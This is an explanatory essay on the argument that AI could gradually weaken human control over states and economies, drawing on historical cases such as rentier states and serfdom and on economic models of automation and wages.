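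Japan's history illustrates both halves of the argument. The country was free to go its own way as long as no stronger power could easily reach it. In the 1630s its rulers severely restricted trade and contact with foreigners, and the limits lasted more than two centuries. In 1853 the United States sent warships to press them to open their ports. The regime fell in 1868, and the new government built railways, factories and a conscript army.

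*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes and others, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) links the internal structure of states to competitive pressure and technology. "Anarchy" is political scientists' term for the absence of any authority above states. If competitive pressure can shape how a state is organised internally, then how much say citizens have in government may depend partly on what helps the state keep up with its rivals.

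Research on earlier centuries offers some support. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) examines why sovereign territorial states prevailed in Europe over alternatives such as leagues of trading cities. A ruler with authority over a whole territory could standardise weights and measures, which helped trade, and the stronger economy went with a greater capacity to wage war. Spruyt argues that this gave territorial states a competitive advantage, and that other communities also copied them. On this account, territorial states could spread even if Europeans didn't prefer them.

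In *Technological Change and the International System*, a statistical study of the last 200 years, Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated among states. They argue that competition is stronger at such times, so leaders who fear attack or coercion do more to speed up adoption. This is evidence of choice under pressure, because the leaders respond before a rival eliminates their country. It can't establish whether competition caused the faster adoption, since there is only one world history to study and much else changed as the balance of power shifted. Faster adoption of the railway or the telephone may also have benefited the people who used them.

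The effect of competition on states depends on their circumstances. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces larger but more decentralised empires where states are sparse, and larger but more centralised states where they are dense. It speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. The paper also questions the popular theory that war made rulers extract more from their subjects, arguing that rulers try to maximise their resources regardless of outside competition. Anyone forecasting that competition will favour states run by AI therefore has to show that such states would be stronger in present conditions, not only that states compete.

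*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI that automates labour could become the source of a country's economic competitiveness, and that rivals could use AI to gain military dominance. Governments would then feel compelled to keep up even if none of them wanted to dominate the others, because with no central authority they can't count on anyone's help. The 0 in the payoff table might mean defeat in war for a government.

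### When competition leaves no choice

Competition is often weak enough to ignore. Whether it forces a practice on everyone depends on four conditions.

A competitor can outgrow its rivals only if its advantage lasts. Suppose each couple in a religious movement raises ten children, but eight leave as adults. The two who remain only replace their parents, so the movement doesn't grow. Similarly, if every delivery company can buy the same AI system within a month, no company keeps its lead long enough to take over the market. The system may still spread to all of them, because each one buys it for fear of falling behind.

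Those differences must also affect growth. An AI-run law firm might earn twice as much per client as its competitors, but if its owner spends the profits on herself and takes on no new clients, the other firms can carry on as before. They come under pressure only if she uses the money to cut her fees or open offices.

Competitors with slack, meaning spare money, time or security, can resist competitive pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, restates Alexander's example of the clothing manufacturer as a case of perfect competition, where prices fall until they only just cover costs and a small pay rise would ruin him. A firm with loyal customers, a patent or little competition can keep its human managers for decades. Slack disappears if investors insist on the highest possible return, or if a new rival has much lower costs.

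The final condition is that no one can enforce a rule on all the relevant competitors. If a city required every delivery company to have a person approve its prices, A could keep its managers without worrying that B would replace its own. But a national government that regulates its own firms strictly may lose business to countries with laxer rules, and states have no government above them.

Organisations meet these conditions to different degrees. A financial trading firm that loses money whenever it is a fraction of a second late can hardly require a person to approve each trade. A village school with no competitor nearby can leave lessons to its teachers as long as parents and the local authority are willing to pay. Cultural variants such as songs and slogans also face selection, but people can switch between them far more easily than a firm can rebuild itself.

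### Competition has also made people rich and free

An obvious objection is that competition has a good record over most of modern history. Firms that compete for customers have made food, clothes and lighting far cheaper than they were two centuries ago, and firms that compete for workers have raised wages. Governments have gained from free and educated citizens, who invent more and pay more tax.

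Alexander thinks that competition often protects people because companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. He also lists spare resources, physical limits and coordination as restraints on competitive traps, but argues that technology weakens these restraints. For instance, an employer can't work people around the clock because they need sleep, but machines don't need it.

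Competition served people well only where serving them was the winning strategy. In the American South, competition among cotton planters gave buyers cheap fibre produced by enslaved workers, who had no wages to spend and no right to leave. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that markets have no built-in moral limits and still sustain human trafficking because some people pay for it.

Competition alone doesn't determine whether serving people will still be the winning strategy once machines can do their work. Customers, for example, could change the payoffs. Suppose enough of them refuse to use a company that has dismissed its managers, so that delegating alone earns only 2 instead of 5. If A expects B to keep humans in charge, A now does better by doing the same, earning 3 instead of 2. If A expects B to delegate, A still does better by delegating, earning 2 instead of 0. The companies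 could settle on either outcome, depending on what each expects of the other. Both could keep humans in charge without a law requiring it, but only if enough customers care about human control and still have money to spend.

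## Why institutions have served people's interests

Firms and governments have often done best by serving people. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to explicit control, meaning that people steer institutions, and to implicit alignment, which arises because institutions need people. They also expect people's control to weaken once institutions no longer need people, and the rest of their argument depends on this premise.

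People's control over a government can depend on its need for their work, as a coup in Germany showed in March 1920. Rebel troops occupied Berlin and the elected government fled. Trade unions called a general strike that stopped trains and cut off power and water, many civil servants refused to work for the new rulers, and the coup collapsed within a week. The election result survived because the coup's leaders couldn't run the country without the people who had voted in it. In a settled democracy, though, a defeated prime minister usually leaves office without a strike, out of habit and respect for the rules.

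Kulveit and colleagues state the premise in stronger and weaker forms. Their summary says that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". If so, institutions would neglect people once they could do without them. Later they say that human involvement at every level of government creates most of the alignment between states and the people they govern. This weaker claim leaves room for other supports, so losing the need for people would be dangerous but might not be fatal. A reader could also take the premise to mean that need is sufficient, and expect any institution that depends on people to treat them decently.

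Nobody can test these claims directly, because no society has ever done without human work. Historians and political scientists can only study places where one kind of dependence on people grew or shrank, such as a king's need for taxes or an army's need for recruits, while other kinds remained. Such cases can show whether greater dependence on people leads institutions to serve them better, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if every kind of dependence disappeared at once.

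### Taxes, armies and schools

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to raise armies to survive, and that armies cost more than rulers owned. They demanded money, food and men from their subjects. When subjects hid their goods, rioted or refused, rulers offered them courts, assemblies and rights in return for their cooperation. In 1297, for example, Edward I of England wanted money for a war against France. After his barons and clergy protested, he promised to take certain taxes only with the consent of the realm.

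Tilly thought this bargaining ended differently in different places. Where trade had made cities rich, as in the Netherlands, rulers had to deal with merchants who could lend money or withhold it. In Russia, where towns and money were scarce, the tsars gave landlords power over the peasants and took what they wanted by force. Rulers in both places needed their subjects badly, but Russian peasants found it much harder to refuse. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes a related doubt from John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxes in the region had led to rural revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

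Some researchers make a similar argument about mass armies and the vote. In the 1950s the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and Sweden adopted general conscription in 1901 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1909. Britain extended the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, the last year of a war for which it had conscripted millions of men. But Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906, and women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army.

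The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied the history of voting rights around the world and found that governments mostly extended the vote to poorer men when they feared revolution. Kulveit and colleagues also count the threat of an uprising as a check on rulers. People can have this leverage even over a government that has no use for their work.

Mass armies later shrank, and governments no longer needed most men as soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) linked the rise of mass armies to railways, which could move and supply millions of men, and their decline to more precise weapons. Britain discharged its last conscripts in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, but men in both countries kept the vote.

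Scheve and Stasavage found that governments taxed the rich most heavily around the mass wars of the twentieth century, when poorer families were sending their sons to fight, and cut the top rates in later decades. The end of mass armies may therefore have weakened ordinary people's bargaining power without changing their formal rights. Other explanations for the tax cuts are possible, such as the growing ease of moving money abroad. Governments also still needed the same men as workers and taxpayers, so the end of mass armies is only a mild test of what happens when states need their people less.

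The history of schooling complicates this account. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states came to provide universal education because they depended on their citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan in support. In research covering about two centuries, Paglayan found that becoming a democracy did not, on average, raise primary school enrolment, because most countries had already enrolled a large share of children before they became democracies. She also found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded schooling after civil wars, as Chile did after its war of 1859, especially in provinces that had rebelled. She argues that frightened elites wanted schools to teach obedience.

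Her findings partly fit the premise, since these governments did need their people to submit. But they built schools to make people less likely to resist, which was meant to weaken people's control over the state. The plan could still backfire on the rulers, because the schools also taught children to read. Kulveit and colleagues think that investment in education and the rule of law helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after about two generations, though both countries also grew rich over that time and relied on the United States for protection.

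### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich governments need their people less than any other governments do, because a small, partly foreign workforce can produce enough oil to pay for a whole state. If governments are responsive to people because they need them, these rentier states should be less democratic than others. Some writers fear that AI could create a similar "intelligence curse".

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of its economy. Countries that relied more on fuel exports were less democratic five years later than he would expect from their income, Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and earlier democracy score. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect.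 Exports of food and other crops did not, which fits the premise because farming employs far more people and brings governments less easy money.

Ross's tests of the reasons for this pattern support the premise less clearly. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic a year later, which fits the argument about taxation. But taking taxes into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded when he looked two or three years ahead. Government spending and military budgets each accounted for a further 6 or 7%. A dictator can use oil money to buy supporters and weapons whether or not he needs his people's taxes, so some of the harm oil does to democracy may have little to do with how much he needs them.

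Ross also reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times. This result later became the centre of the dispute. It matters because oil-rich countries may have something else in common, perhaps a history of foreign rule or weak parliaments, that would have kept them undemocratic anyway.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their objection on this possibility. Using data going back to 1800, they tracked how each country changed as its income from oil and minerals rose and fell. Among 53 countries that relied on such resources, more resource income went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 had no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

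Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to reach a different conclusion. They pointed out that a country can become more democratic even while oil holds it back. Oil producers did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster.

Andersen and Ross also argued that 1800 was the wrong year to start from. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' local assets or forced them to accept terms that favored the governments more. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate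 of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

The timing favours the premise that governments serve citizens because they need them. Oil seems to have made little difference to democracy until the profits went to governments, which then needed less help from their citizens. The estimated effect is modest, though. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil income explains about 3% of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. Their estimates also depend on the year they choose as the turning point. For the same increase in oil income, democracy scores fall by one point on a 100-point scale over five years if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. They acknowledge that they can't prove the transfer of profits to governments was the cause.

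Later researchers questioned which countries the data included. Smith and Waldner (2020), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, focus on the Arabian Peninsula, where oil may have affected which small monarchies survived as independent states. If larger neighbours absorbed similar monarchies without oil, the data would include the autocracies with oil but omit the ones without it, which would make oil look more harmful than it was. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), they argue that scholars mistook the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide rule. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the opposite pattern in Latin America, where the political scientist Thad Dunning found that dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further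 from agreement than they were a decade or so earlier.

Norway is the best-known exception. It found a large oil field in 1969 and stayed one of the most democratic countries. By 1969, its parliament had controlled the government for more than 80 years, and women had been voting in national elections since 1913. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* suggests that already being an established democracy was important. The study compared 12 countries after oil shocks with weighted mixtures of countries that had resembled them beforehand but had no shock. The shocks harmed democracy in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Wealth may also have helped. In Ross's model, a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800,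 but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Norway still needs its people, however. It puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad and spends only a small part of the fund each year, so taxes on wages and purchases still pay for most government spending. Norwegians also staff the ministries, the army and nearly every business. Their democracy has survived a huge windfall, but the country has depended on their work throughout.

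### When being needed leads to bondage

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar offered an explanation of slavery and serfdom that reverses the premise. If a peasant can grow ten sacks of grain a year on free land, no landlord can hire him for less than ten, so the landlord makes no profit from him. If the law forbids the peasant to leave, and he needs four sacks to live, the landlord can take the other six. Landlords therefore have the most to gain from bondage where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. Domar thought that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who live off other people's work could not all exist together. Russia conquered vast territories in the sixteenth century, and its law code of 1649 bound peasants permanently to their landlords.

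From 1347 the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans, which made workers scarce in western Europe. English landowners tried to keep labour cheap, and a law of 1351 ordered workers to accept the wages they had earned before the plague. But landowners also competed for the remaining workers, peasants ran away to get better terms, and serfdom had largely disappeared from England by about 1500. Over the next few centuries, lords in Poland, Prussia and Bohemia instead tightened their control, and peasants who had once been fairly free became serfs.

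The comparison is imperfect. Izdebski and colleagues (2022), who studied ancient pollen for traces of abandoned farmland, concluded that the plague had barely reduced farming in parts of eastern Europe. Labour may have been scarce there because few people lived on a lot of land, rather than because of the plague. Historians also disagree about why the two regions diverged. Robert Brenner emphasised that western villages were better able to organise against their lords, while others point to the towns where western peasants could find refuge, or to the profits that eastern lords made by exporting grain.

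The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed in a 2011 model why a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce forced labor. Scarcity raises the value of what a captive worker produces, which gives an employer more reason to use force. It also raises what the worker could earn elsewhere, which gives him more reason to escape and makes him harder to hold by force. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily he can escape.

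Serfdom shows that being needed is not enough to protect people. A ruler or employer who needs someone's work can get it by paying or by force, and will find paying more attractive when the worker can leave, hide, organise or fight. Being needed gives people power only when they can withhold what others need from them. Losing their economic value could spare people from enslavement, because nobody gains by enslaving a worker whose work is worthless, but it would not give anyone a reason to feed them.

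### People whom nobody needs

A retired woman with advanced dementia does no paid work, pays little tax and could not defend her country, but in a rich country she will probably still have a pension, a doctor and someone to help her dress. Rich countries spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who have permanently stopped working. Spending on this scale would be very hard to explain if institutions looked after people only when the institutions needed them.

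Votes can't fully explain why states support retired and disabled people, though older people do vote in large numbers. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent about as much on pensions as undemocratic countries of similar wealth and age. Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889 under Otto von Bismarck, who opposed democracy and wanted to draw workers away from the socialists. Many people with severe intellectual disabilities receive expensive lifelong care, even though they often can't vote.

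Families provide much of that care and campaign for the rest. A mother who looks after her disabled son acts out of love and doesn't need his labour. But she may be a nurse or a taxpayer, and a government that abandoned her son would face her opposition. Workers also back pensions because they expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their parents themselves. People whose labour is needed therefore often protect people whose labour isn't, so the care the second group receives is a poor guide to how people would be treated if nobody's labour were needed.

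Norms can also protect people. Many religions treat care for the weak as a duty, and courts can enforce a disabled person's rights even if she has no relatives. But Nazi Germany showed how quickly a government can override such norms. Its propaganda described disabled people as a waste of money, and from 1939 its officials and doctors murdered more than 200,000 disabled and mentally ill people. Germany was one of the richest countries in Europe, so a country's ability to afford care does not guarantee that its government will want to provide it.

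Some of the resistance to these killings came from people whose cooperation the government needed. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the murders in a sermon and warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, wounded soldiers and everyone who grew old would be in danger too. Relatives had also begun to protest. Hitler, who wanted calm at home during the war, stopped the gassings at the main killing centres that month. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly, by starvation and drugs, until the end of the war.

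Institutions' need for people is one of several supports for people's interests. Need alone is not enough, since the serfs of eastern Europe were needed and still treated badly. Nor does every person have to be needed, since institutions also serve hundreds of millions of pensioners who no longer work. Whether a whole population could stay safe without being needed is still unknown. The other supports, which are laws, habits and goodwill, have always been backed by people who could strike, refuse an order or stop paying taxes. If AI replaced taxpayers, soldiers and officials together, even the nurse with the disabled son would be no more needed than he is, and both would have to rely on these other supports. The record suggests that they would be most likely to hold where they were already strong before the need declined, as they were in Norway before the oil.

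## Whether human work will keep its value

In 1950 the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro Worker* (2026), but the job later disappeared. Tractors had already taken over much farm work, and by 1900 there were too few blacksmiths for the census to count separately. Yet wages rose over the twentieth century, and most people who lost a job to a machine eventually found other work.

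They could do so partly because machines made goods cheaper, which left customers with money for other things, many of which only people could provide. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who have tried to measure how much past growth came from automation, think most of the gain comes after the machine arrives. A firm replaces a worker when the machine costs about the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first, but the machine then improves much faster than the worker would have.

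New kinds of work also appeared, and only people could do them. AI might change this. Kulveit and colleagues note that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves a person to decide which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both. If AI can also learn new jobs as they appear, a former switchboard operator has no new job to move to. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff makes this objection to an influential 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which he says assumes that only humans can develop new tasks. He compares workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from 25 million a century ago to fewer than 7 million.

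### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply that people will have work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a lawyer earns $300 an hour and types twice as fast as her assistant. An hour of his typing saves her half an hour, which is worth $150, so she gains by hiring him at any wage below that. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo applied to trade between countries two centuries ago. It could apply to AI too, because computing power that does one job can't do another at the same time. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which people are like ants compared with AI. The AI might still benefit from trading with people, since its own time would always have some other use.

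The lawyer can't copy herself, though, while an AI company can run as many copies of its software as it has computers for. If a machine can do an hour's work for 50 cents of computing, no employer will pay a person more than 50 cents for that hour. Unemployment would be low, and she might still find a full-time job, but it would pay $20 a week. If the law set a higher minimum wage, she would probably have no job.

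Fifty cents is only an example, and the limit on her wage could be much higher. If the owner of the computers could earn $40 from another use of them, replacing the worker would cost $40, and she could ask for almost that much. Machines that cheap would also make many goods cheap, so her wage would buy more of them. Comparative advantage therefore supports the forecast that people will have work, but it doesn't determine whether they can live on the pay.

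### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh worked out when wages would fall. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. They break all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognising the expression on a student's face. New jobs only combine these tasks in new ways. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, writes it down, reads the answer and judges it, all of which people did long before AI.

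Korinek and Suh rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task up to a certain point in the ranking, which moves up over time, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest, as in a restaurant with ten cooks and one waiter.

When machines take over another task, the economy produces more, which pushes wages up by raising the value of the work that only people can do. But people also have fewer tasks to share among themselves, which pushes wages down by making their labour less scarce. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to an economy with ten units of machinery for each unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another. Output and wages are both 1 when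 machines do none of the tasks.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. They fall back to their starting level at about 91%, even though only people can do the remaining 9%. By then, each human task has as much labour as each automated task has machinery, so human time is no longer scarce. Some people have to work alongside machines on tasks that either can do, and their pay equals the return on a machine. Wages fall more steeply when it is harder to substitute one task for another. In one example from Korinek and Suh, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by roughly 85%.

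The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them. With 100 units of machinery instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because a much larger economy would depend on the few tasks left to people. Wages therefore depend on whether automation, which makes human labour less scarce, outpaces investment, which makes it scarcer. If machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

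Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income.

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise almost as fast.
- If they take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the end. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
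- If they need only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If they quickly take over a large share of tasks but leave many that are hard to automate, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

By Korinek and Suh's formulas, complete automation cuts the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of almost two-thirds, even as the economy grows enormously. This result depends on the assumption that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which they defend by arguing that a brain can do only a finite amount of computing. If automation always leaves enough tasks for humans and investment keeps up, wages can rise forever.

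Scarce resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals that receives 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in the slow first scenario. But people could reserve some jobs for themselves, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. The model has a single household that earns all the wages and owns all the machines, so nobody goes hungry when wages collapse, whereas in reality many people own little besides their ability to work.

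### Bottlenecks, and why they may not last

Many economists expect that tasks machines can't do will protect workers for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to do the parts of the job that computers can't.

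AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* extends this argument to conclude that workers should hope for AI that is much better than they are at the jobs it takes. A self-service till that is barely cheaper than a cashier replaces her but hardly lowers prices. But if AI made medical diagnosis almost free, patients could spend the savings on nursing, and nurses' pay might rise. The argument depends on AI leaving some work to people.

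Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what would happen if AI could do any job given enough computing power, and computing power kept growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without it, and "supplementary" if it can. Energy production and deliveries are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage won't reserve essential work for people. Suppose AI produces all the energy and people make all the deliveries. Energy production grows with computing power, while the number of drivers limits deliveries. Deliveries therefore become more valuable until it is worth using some of the computing power for them as well. When one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods itself, and its costs set the price of each. People may still work alongside AI in these jobs, but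 the number of workers no longer limits output.

A novelist might keep her job because replacing her isn't worth the computing power. But she couldn't charge more than that computing would cost, because a publisher would then replace her. In Restrepo's model, nobody's wage can rise above the value of the computing needed to do the same work. If total wages stay at 60 while the economy grows from 100 to 6,000, the labour share falls from 60% to 1%. Restrepo expects this share to approach zero, with almost all income going to whoever owns the computers.

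Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, workers could form an AI-free zone, produce what they used to produce and be better off. He admits that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land. The argument applies only to workers as a group, so some could lose badly.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the earlier economy in Restrepo's comparison has no computing power at all. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under complete automation equals the wage with no automation. Today's workers earn much more than that because they already have machines. An AI-free zone would also need tractors and factories, whose owners might earn more by letting AI use them.

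Workers' experience of the change would depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects them to move gradually from one task to the next while total wages rise. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by software, each advance could suddenly eliminate a task. A translator might lose drafting one year and editing the next, and her pay would drop sharply once software could do the last task she was needed for.

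Good wages would not necessarily preserve workers' influence. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in his AGI economy their absence would make little difference to output. So nurses and novelists might earn more than they do now and still be unable to win concessions by striking.

### Robots Are Us

In the models so far, the economy as a whole gets richer. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) built a model in which better technology can eventually make the economy poorer, even though much of the work still requires people.

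The model economy makes two products, called corn and prayer. Corn stands for goods that machines can make, and producing it requires physical capital and software. Prayer stands for personal services, which only people can provide. People work when young and live on their savings when old, and each period lasts 30 to 40 years. Some workers can choose between writing software and providing services.

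At first, software lasts for only one period. Then an invention lets 70% of it survive into the next, and programmers do well because their work is worth more. But old software accumulates and does the job as well as new software, so demand for programmers falls. Most of them go back to providing services, and the extra supply lowers the price of services and everyone's wages.

| | Highest point | Long run |
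|---|---|---|
| National income | 7.8% above its starting level | 4.2% below |
| Wages | 7.6% above | 24.8% below |
| Labour share of income (75.0% at the start) | 75.7% | 57.5% |

National income falls because the young pay for the next generation's machinery out of their wages, and when wages fall, they save less. They also spend part of their savings on the rights to old software, which leaves less for machinery. After six periods the economy has over 50% more software but 65% less physical capital. People who are young when the invention arrives gain the equivalent of 14.2% in lifetime welfare, while those born in the long run lose 16.5%.

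These results depend heavily on how much people save. In the simulation above, the young save 20% of what they earn. When Benzell and colleagues raised this to 85%, national income ended 16.8% higher, wages ended only 2.2% lower and later generations were better off than before the invention. An 85% saving rate is unrealistic for a household, but the rate has to be this high in the model because only the young save. In reality, companies also reinvest profits, and wealthy families leave money to their children. Income also doesn't fall in the model if software can easily replace physical capital.

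In the pessimistic simulation, the interest rate more than doubles, but people still save the same share of their income because the model fixes that share. The model also assumes that parents leave nothing to their children. Benzell and colleagues cite evidence that most families don't behave as if they shared one budget across generations, but even modest inheritances might reduce the damage. Kotlikoff says journals repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural. It is best read as proof that better technology can make an economy poorer under certain conditions, which nobody has shown to hold.

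Output could also shrink for lack of customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers an economy in which most people have no money to buy what machines make, and the few who have money already own everything they want. Firms would then cut production. This would happen only if rich people ran out of things to buy or invest in, and so far they have shown little sign of that.

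### The evidence up to 2026

Kulveit and colleagues note that the US labour share stayed at around 60% for over a century. A narrower official measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI chatbots can't have caused that part. Economists have blamed foreign competition and the growth of a few very large firms.

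The clearest sign of harm is among people just starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers, but they found no widespread displacement across the workforce. AI may be taking over the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners. But US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Programming is both highly exposed to AI and concentrated in those companies, so the causes are hard to separate.

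Other researchers have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant change in pay or hours from using AI chatbots. However, their data came from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when the tools were much weaker. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, quoted in *Maybe AI is Not Such a Big Job Killer* (2026), conclude that the evidence better fits a tool that makes workers more productive than one that replaces them on a large scale.

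Productivity figures are also ambiguous. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that output per hour in the United States grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively, grew by only 0.07%. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale and saving firms a lot of money, the second figure would probably be higher.

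All this is good evidence that AI had not made most human work worthless by 2026, but it is poor evidence about the long run, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise at first whether or not they later collapse. Someone who saw only the first three rows of the table above would conclude that automation was excellent for workers. The trouble young workers are having doesn't prove that a collapse is coming either, since Restrepo's model includes temporary falls in pay from which workers recover.

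The labour share might give an earlier warning than wages. In the table it falls from the start and is down to 65% by the time wages peak. But it can fall for many other reasons, and heavy investment can keep it up while automation continues. Following people who lose jobs to AI would be more informative. If they find new kinds of work and AI takes those over within a year or two, the history of switchboard operators and blacksmiths is no longer a good guide.

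### Giving up on skills in advance

People may stop learning skills long before machines can do the same work. Suppose a translation course costs a student $60,000 in fees and lost wages, and raises her pay by $6,000 a year. Over a 35-year career she would earn an extra $210,000, so the course is a good investment. If she expects software to take over translation in eight years, she would expect to earn only $48,000 more, which is less than the course costs, so she is better off not enrolling. Her decision makes sense given what she expects, even if the software never arrives.

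Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms do it too, when they cut training for jobs they expect to automate and spend the money on AI instead. Fewer people then learn the skill and AI improves faster, which makes the expected automation more likely. A shortage of translators would raise their pay and might draw some students back, but those students would need years of training and would have to believe that the higher pay would last.

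Employers also have a reason to leave training to their rivals. A law firm may lose money on its trainees for three years and earn it back once they are experienced. If AI can do the trainees' work slightly more cheaply, each firm can save by hiring fewer of them and recruiting experienced lawyers from other firms. If every firm does this, experienced lawyers become scarce, and the firms may end up worse off than if they had all kept training.

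Low pay can have the same effect even if nobody is thinking about the future. Sachs and Kotlikoff, in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, describe an economy in which smart machines push down the wages of young people, who then can't afford to invest as much in their own skills or in physical capital. The next generation starts out with less of both and earns even less. Each generation may be worse off than the one before until the decline levels off. Sachs and Kotlikoff also find that suitable transfers between generations could leave every generation better off.

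Replacing workers would be harder to undo if their skills were lost. A country that later wanted human translators would have to train new ones, perhaps with few people left to teach them.

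## Whether owning capital keeps people in charge

If machines took over all paid work, the income that had gone to wages would go to the owners of capital. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year, of which workers receive 600 and owners of capital 400. After full automation, the owners would receive the whole 1,000. Since the owners are people, people would still receive 100% of income. Tom Davidson raises this objection to the gradual disempowerment argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He found little in Kulveit and colleagues' paper to explain why AI systems would come to own anything.

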